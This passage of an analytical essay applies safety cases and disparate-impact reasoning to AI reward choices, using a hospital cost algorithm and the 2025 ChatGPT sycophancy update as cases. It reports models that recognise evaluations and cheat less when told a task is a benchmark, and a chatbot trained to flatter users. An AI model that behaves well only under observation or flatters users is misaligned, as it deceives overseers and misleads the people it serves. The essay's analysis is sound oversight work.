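In the earlier example, a chatbot's reward includes a small bonus for likely thumbs-up clicks. The feared harm is that the chatbot will please users by endorsing a dangerous plan to stop a medicine. The safety case's main claim is that, after this training, the chatbot endorses such a plan in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the conversations where users raise one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
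|---|---|
| Graders recognise the harm | Pharmacists define it, then grade a set of answers into which the developer has mixed known bad ones |
| The harm is rare in tests | 30,000 graded conversations with no failures |
| The tests resemble real use | Test conversations based on real users' requests, and a comparison of results before and after a limited release |
| The reward doesn't favour the harm | Pharmacists' review of the highest-scoring answers, a sandwiching experiment, and retraining with different weights on the thumbs-up bonus |
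| The conditions will hold | A fixed version of the chatbot, fixed instructions, monitoring, and a rule for when the case expires |

The developer could support the main claim without the evidence about the reward, since a low rate after training is enough to show that training hasn't pushed the rate above the limit. But then the case wouldn't explain why the rate is low. If the reward favours dangerous answers and the chatbot hasn't learned to give them yet, another week of training could change the result. The evidence overlaps heavily with what a developer needs to validate a reward, but here the developer has to assemble it before release.

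Even a careful safety case is less certain than its individual sub-claims. If each of the five sub-claims is 95% likely, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 75%. Being 95% confident in the test result therefore does not justify being 95% confident in the conclusion.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

The figure of 30,000 comes from a standard calculation. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

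$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, $n$ has to be about 30,000 trials, or about 47,000 if there is a single failure. If a pharmacist needs two minutes per conversation, 30,000 conversations take 1,000 hours, which a large developer can easily staff.

A system can meet the limit and still be likely to fail this test. A chatbot that fails once in 20,000 conversations is twice as safe as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. A developer with a reasonably safe system should plan for a larger test that allows a few failures, and should fix the number of trials in advance. Otherwise it could keep restarting the test until it got a run with no failures.

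If the graders miss one bad answer in five, the developer needs 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. The trials also have to be really different from each other. If the developer writes 100 questions and rewords each one 300 times, and the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, the test amounts to 100 trials and the upper bound is 3%.

Counting failures is impractical for catastrophes. By the same formula, showing directly that a system causes a mass-casualty event less than once in ten million years would take 30 million years without one. Buhl and colleagues' sketch therefore relies on the chatbot's inability to cause such harm. That argument no longer works once a system is capable enough, and the developer then has to rely on safeguards or on the system's tendencies, which are harder to establish.

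### Models that suspect a test

The calculation assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

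Suppose, as a worst case, that a chatbot behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and that it considers this in 96% of trials. Only 1,200 of the 30,000 trials would then be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound would be 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000.

That is probably far too pessimistic, because a model can raise the possibility that it is being tested without changing what it does. The evidence on how often behaviour changes is thin. Anthropic's analysis, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema fairly criticises Anthropic for barely estimating whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

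*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the added line was a much blunter hint than most tests contain. But if a chatbot failed five times as often in real use as in tests, a developer would need 150,000 test trials without a failure to support a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 in real use.

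OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how AI agents responded to things like warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose significantly changed success rates, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

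A developer can't apply a standard discount for test awareness. It has to measure the gap between tests and real use for its own system, which requires data from real use. OpenAI has begun tracking this gap. A limited release can supply the data, but it exposes the first users to the harm that the safety case was supposed to rule out. Replaying real conversations from an older chatbot avoids this exposure, although users may respond differently to the new one.

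Evidence about a system's internals might eventually help. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving a developer 100 models, an unknown number of which behave well only when they think someone is watching. The developer would have to identify those models by their internals, using only situations in which all the models behave identically. A developer who passed would have some basis for trusting a clean test. Until then, a regulator should treat the $3/n$ figure as the least uncertainty a developer can claim.

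### A safety case beside a Griggs defence

The two kinds of justification differ in almost every practical respect:

| | *Griggs* defence | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proven disparate impact | A planned decision, such as releasing a system |
| Burden | The worker proves harm, then the employer has to persuade | The developer has to persuade from the start |
| Standard | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The risk is acceptably low under stated conditions |
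| Reviewer | A court that hears both sides | An internal team, an outside auditor or a regulator |
| Consequence of failure | Liability, and usually an end to the practice | No licence or release if a regulator is in charge, otherwise whatever the company decides |

The difference in standard matters most for training objectives. Under *Griggs*, a rule must do enough good to excuse its harm, whereas a safety case must show that the harm is small enough. A harmless reward could therefore pass a safety case even if it achieves nothing useful, while a very useful reward could fail one. A basic safety case also does not require the developer to look for a less harmful alternative, although British safety law imposes a similar duty by requiring many operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

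A safety case also has no built-in opponent. In a discrimination suit, the rejected applicants hire an expert to find flaws in the employer's validation study. An AI developer writes its own safety case, and the reviewers may work for the developer or depend on it for their next contract.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

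Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

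The main criticism of safety cases is that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think so, and that a long document can reassure people who would have been more careful without it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. The Nimrod aircraft's dangerous design had gone unnoticed for decades before anyone wrote a safety case, so the Nimrod disaster doesn't show that a simple set of design rules would have done better.

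Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment do more of the work. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe rather than that it is safe. For AI, a regulator could pay a second team to write the strongest case against release, with the same access to records as the developer's team. This would restore some of what a plaintiff's expert contributes in court. The developer should also have to list every unresolved doubt at the front of its safety case, so that readers don't miss the equivalent of the hazards BAE left open.

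### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that require large developers of the most capable AI models to publish a *safety framework*, a company's general plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. A safety case covers one system and must also explain why following the plan makes that system safe enough.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
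|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Developer must prove the system is safe | No | No | No |

California also requires developers to share their assessments of catastrophic risk, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk. A developer who publishes a bad argument in good faith still complies. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. Even under that bill, the state would probably have had to prove in court that the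 risk was unreasonable.

The Illinois audit is less like a safety case than it sounds. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and could find full compliance with a framework whose danger thresholds are far too high. The framework and audit duties start a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer must also alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That duty, like the 72-hour one, begins only after something has gone wrong.

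The laws also leave out most of the harms that a bad reward is likely to cause. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that persuaded hundreds of people, in separate conversations, to stop taking their medicines would not meet that definition.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Whether this would amount to a burden of persuasion depends on what happens when an assessment is unconvincing.

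### What the laboratories do voluntarily

Some developers have gone further than the laws. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, requires an internal review of a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and on its safeguards. An internal group reviews these reports before the company's leaders decide whether to release the model. The reports could supply much of the material for a safety case.

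Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks much more like a full safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. It then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. One sub-claim, which at least indirectly concerns the training objective, is that the particular training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed.

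Phrases like "somewhat unlikely" honestly reflect how little anyone knows, but readers can't tell from them what level of risk Anthropic would have refused to accept. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Anthropic has also arranged outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the past year. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October, and METR will publish its own conclusions. This is an improvement on QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case, provided METR has the time to use the access.

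The August report also showed how an assurance can fail. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and that it downgraded its February verdict. A safety argument that relies on a filter holds only where the filter is running, so the scope of a safety case needs checking as carefully as its test results. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but an outside reviewer who checked the contractors' system in February could have found the gap six months earlier.

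## The full test applied to a hospital algorithm and a chatbot

No AI developer appears to have had to defend an objective through every step of the disparate impact test, but we can try the test on two well-documented cases. One is a hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, and the other is a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The verdicts on who would have won at each step are hypothetical.

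Those verdicts depend on whether the standard of justification is the Office of Legal Counsel's weak one, the strict one from *Lanning*, or the middle one, which requires independent evidence that the objective does enough good to matter.

### The hospital algorithm: who was worse off

Many American hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by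 UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum.

The study used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same scores, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses probably don't explain the gap.

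A comparison of selection rates would not have shown this harm. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those in the top 3%, so the algorithm was about 1.6 times as likely to pick a Black patient as a white patient. By the four-fifths rule, the algorithm seems to harm white patients. The harm to Black patients shows up only in a comparison of equally ill patients. A critic would need medical records to make that comparison, and a court would have to accept it as the right baseline.

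Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated closing the gap by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year the algorithm was predicting. A real algorithm wouldn't have that information in advance, so it would probably raise the Black share by less.

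### The hospital algorithm: what caused the gap

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged \$35,541 for Black patients and \$34,059 for white patients.

But Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

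The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target variable, and tested them on patients whose records they had kept out of training. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table gives what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for:

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
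|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Outsiders usually can't run this retraining comparison on a chatbot. Because only the target changed, the comparison is strong evidence that the choice of target affects who gets help. It covers a single hospital, but the developer later repeated the main analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias, so the developer could have found the problem itself.

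### The hospital algorithm: defending cost

On 25 October 2019, the heads of New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reports. This shifted the burden to the company, but more harshly than in *Griggs*, because the officials told UnitedHealth to disprove the disparate impact rather than justify it.

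UnitedHealth responded publicly that the study had found its model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." Predicting cost accurately doesn't establish that cost was the right thing to predict, and the same is true of a hiring model that correlates with supervisor ratings.

The response would probably have been enough under the weak standard. Hospitals already have cost data, sicker patients do tend to cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Cost was also the industry's usual target. The developer would have lost under the strict standard, because a model trained on chronic illnesses could find patients for the programme without predicting cost.

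Under the middle standard, the result depends on what the developer has to show. The patients picked by the total-cost model were 3% of the sample but had 10.5% of its active chronic illnesses, so predicting cost is much better than choosing at random. Cost therefore passes if the target only has to be useful overall. It fails if the developer also has to show that the target means the same thing for each group, as a good validation study would, because the \$1,801 difference is direct evidence that it doesn't.

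In its defence, UnitedHealth also said that the score was only one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Obermeyer and colleagues had already checked whether doctors' decisions corrected the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, if any.

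Industry analyst Cynthia Burghard asked whether the fault was in the tool or in how one hospital had used it. The developer's national data suggest the tool was at fault, since the scores themselves were biased. But the hospital decided to let a high score qualify patients automatically, and it would have had to defend that decision.

### The hospital algorithm: a better target

Whether a critic could win by proposing an alternative depends on how success is measured. The model trained on chronic illnesses picked patients who accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model, so a developer could argue that the alternative was about a quarter less effective. The developer would probably win under the Office of Legal Counsel's rule, which favours the defendant if effectiveness is reasonably debatable. But the alternative was about 40% better when measured by illness.

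I think the critic's best alternative is the model trained on avoidable costs, in the middle row of the table. Care management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, and this model found more of those costs than the total-cost model did. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have reason to switch. The model also raised the Black share of the group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

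Counting chronic illnesses has its own weakness as a target, because an illness appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. People who see doctors less often may therefore look healthier than they are. The model with the most equal results in the table might still underestimate Black patients' needs.

The researchers contacted the developer and suggested a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With the original target, Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

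Searching for a better target may also now require less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a method that uses 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, to choose the least biased of the same three targets.

### The hospital algorithm: what happened next

Obermeyer and colleagues were working unpaid with the developer and hoped the improvements would go into a later version. It is unclear whether hospitals received that version, or how New York's investigation ended. Another company, Milliman (2020), tested its own risk models for the kind of bias the study had found.

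Cost remains a common target. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, Medicare's formula for paying private insurers predicts spending from historical data, and more than \$450 billion a year depends on it. Spending is a more natural target there because the formula sets payments rather than choosing patients. But if doctors have spent too little on some groups, the formula can perpetuate the underspending.

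A 2024 federal rule prohibits health providers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools." These include tools that assess patients' health or recommend disease management, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, so the rule seems to cover an algorithm like this one. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that could discriminate. But that duty concerns tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex or age, and this algorithm's fault was in its target. The duty also falls on the hospital, which didn't choose the target. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that the government's plans for enforcing the rule had become less clear.

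The rule remains in force, except for its provisions on gender identity, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026). In July the federal health department, HHS, ended disparate impact liability under separate rules on race discrimination in programmes it funds. HHS will still consider statistics as evidence of intent, but that would help little against a developer who chose cost because everybody else did. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, points out that private individuals had been unable to bring disparate impact claims under those rules since 2001, so the agency's decision removes the remaining way to pursue them.

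New York has moved in the opposite direction. In July 2024 its financial regulator told insurers to test the AI they use for underwriting and pricing, and to look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate impact, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. These instructions are close to the structure of *Griggs*, but they don't cover how hospitals choose patients for extra care.

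### The ChatGPT update: harm without a comparison group

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

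The natural comparison was between the new version and the old one, since there was no protected group to compare with everybody else. OpenAI relied on this comparison when it described the update as "noticeably more sycophantic." But OpenAI published no rate of flattery for either version in its two accounts, and before the launch it had no test designed to measure one. An outsider measuring the difference would have had only a few days to collect answers from the new version. A duty to keep withdrawn versions for auditors would remove that time limit.

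### The ChatGPT update: several changes at once

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed, among other things, the model's data and its use of memory. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less specific. It presented users' ratings as a routine part of training and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller account. The difference between the two accounts matters for an audit because reducing the weight on an old signal is not the same repair as removing a new one.

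Neither account includes a retraining comparison, so the cause is still a plausible guess. To separate the effects of just three changes and their combinations, OpenAI would have to train eight versions, or 24 training runs if it trained each version three times. Unless OpenAI chose to run that experiment, it would be reasonable to treat the changes as a single practice, as American law allows when parts can't be separated.

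A less demanding test could separate two explanations that OpenAI gives together for the model's flattery. Users' ratings may have rewarded agreeable answers, or adding any signal might have weakened the main one. OpenAI could replace the ratings with a signal for something unrelated to flattery, such as correct arithmetic, and give it the same influence on training. If the model became just as flattering, the weakened main signal would be the more likely cause.

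### The ChatGPT update: good test results

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call."

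Under the weak standard, the new reward signal would pass as easily as the invented thumbs-up term did earlier, and the favourable tests would strengthen the defence.

The strict standard would reject the signal because people had been using the previous version without it. But it would also reject an excellent new reward for the same reason.

The middle standard requires evidence that doesn't depend on the reward, and OpenAI had little. OpenAI says its user tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. The company had therefore trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it partly on the same thing. If people like flattery, the test results will improve as the model flatters them more. The standard evaluations covered areas such as maths, coding and general usefulness, and OpenAI admits they weren't broad or deep enough to catch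 flattery.

The testers' doubts were weak evidence, but they were some of the only evidence that didn't come from users' approval. If OpenAI had carried the burden of persuasion, those doubts should have been enough to delay the launch for further tests. A few weeks' delay would have done little harm compared with the risk of misleading hundreds of millions of people.

However, a standard that applies only after someone has proved harm would not have changed what happened in April, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, much faster than a court could have acted. A duty to justify the reward before release might have prevented the episode.

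### The ChatGPT update: alternatives and promises

A critic of this update would have had an unusually good alternative to propose, because the previous version already existed and worked. But OpenAI could have argued that the old version was arguably less effective by the company's measure, since users in its tests seemed to like the new one. As with the hospital algorithm, the developer's measure of success favours the objective in dispute.

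Restoring the old version removed the immediate harm but didn't settle whether users' ratings belong in the reward. Giving the ratings less weight might have kept whatever was useful about them, but OpenAI would have had to train and grade a model with that reward to find out.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process, and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, offer early versions to volunteers and publish known limitations with each update. These are sensible changes, and the promise to block launches moves some of the burden onto the people at the company who want to release a model. But OpenAI didn't promise to publish its reward signals or their weights, so outsiders can't check whether the objective has improved.

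Concern about flattery continued after the rollback. Georgetown Law published a *Tech Brief* on the subject in response to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot sent them "spiraling." Such stories show that the harm can be serious, but not how common it is or whether it has become rarer.

### Who held the evidence

The documented facts about who held the evidence differ sharply between the two cases. The last three rows give the hypothetical verdicts on the justification step:

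| | Hospital algorithm | ChatGPT update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | The hospital and the researchers; the developer had national data | Users had their own conversations; OpenAI had data on all of them |
| Evidence of cause | The researchers, who knew the target and could train other models | OpenAI |
| Evidence for the objective | The developer and the hospital | OpenAI |
| Evidence about alternatives | The researchers, then the developer as well | OpenAI |
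| Weak standard | Developer probably wins | OpenAI probably wins |
| Middle standard | Depends on whether the target must work equally well for each group | OpenAI loses on the evidence it had |
| Strict standard | Developer loses | OpenAI loses, but so would most developers with a good new reward |

Obermeyer and colleagues could work through every step of the hospital case because they had the scores, the medical records and the target variable. They call this a rare opportunity, since most such algorithms are proprietary. With only the scores, they might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. In the chatbot case, almost everything the public knows about the cause comes from what the company responsible chose to publish.

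### Harm that people like

The workers at Duke Power knew that the diploma rule kept them out of better jobs, but a user whom ChatGPT flatters may enjoy the conversation and give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI could argue that users are the best judges of what helps them, and that auditors who overrule them are imposing their own preference for blunt answers.

That argument is reasonable for tone but weak for advice. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound usually doesn't know, so their approval of the answer is poor evidence that it is right. An experienced investor would be a better judge. But when someone wants comfort after a bereavement, their own reaction may be the best evidence available. A developer would therefore have to say what the chatbot is for in different kinds of conversation before anyone could test whether users' ratings measure it well.

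In its first account, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people discover that the advice was bad. But a person who puts their savings into a weak business may blame bad luck when it fails and remain grateful for the encouragement. Long-term ratings would then contain the same error as thumbs-up ratings.

OpenAI also said it would let people choose among several personalities. That accommodates different tastes, as long as the choice affects only tone. An auditor could check this by submitting the same flawed business plan under each personality and asking graders whether the chatbot still points out the flaw.
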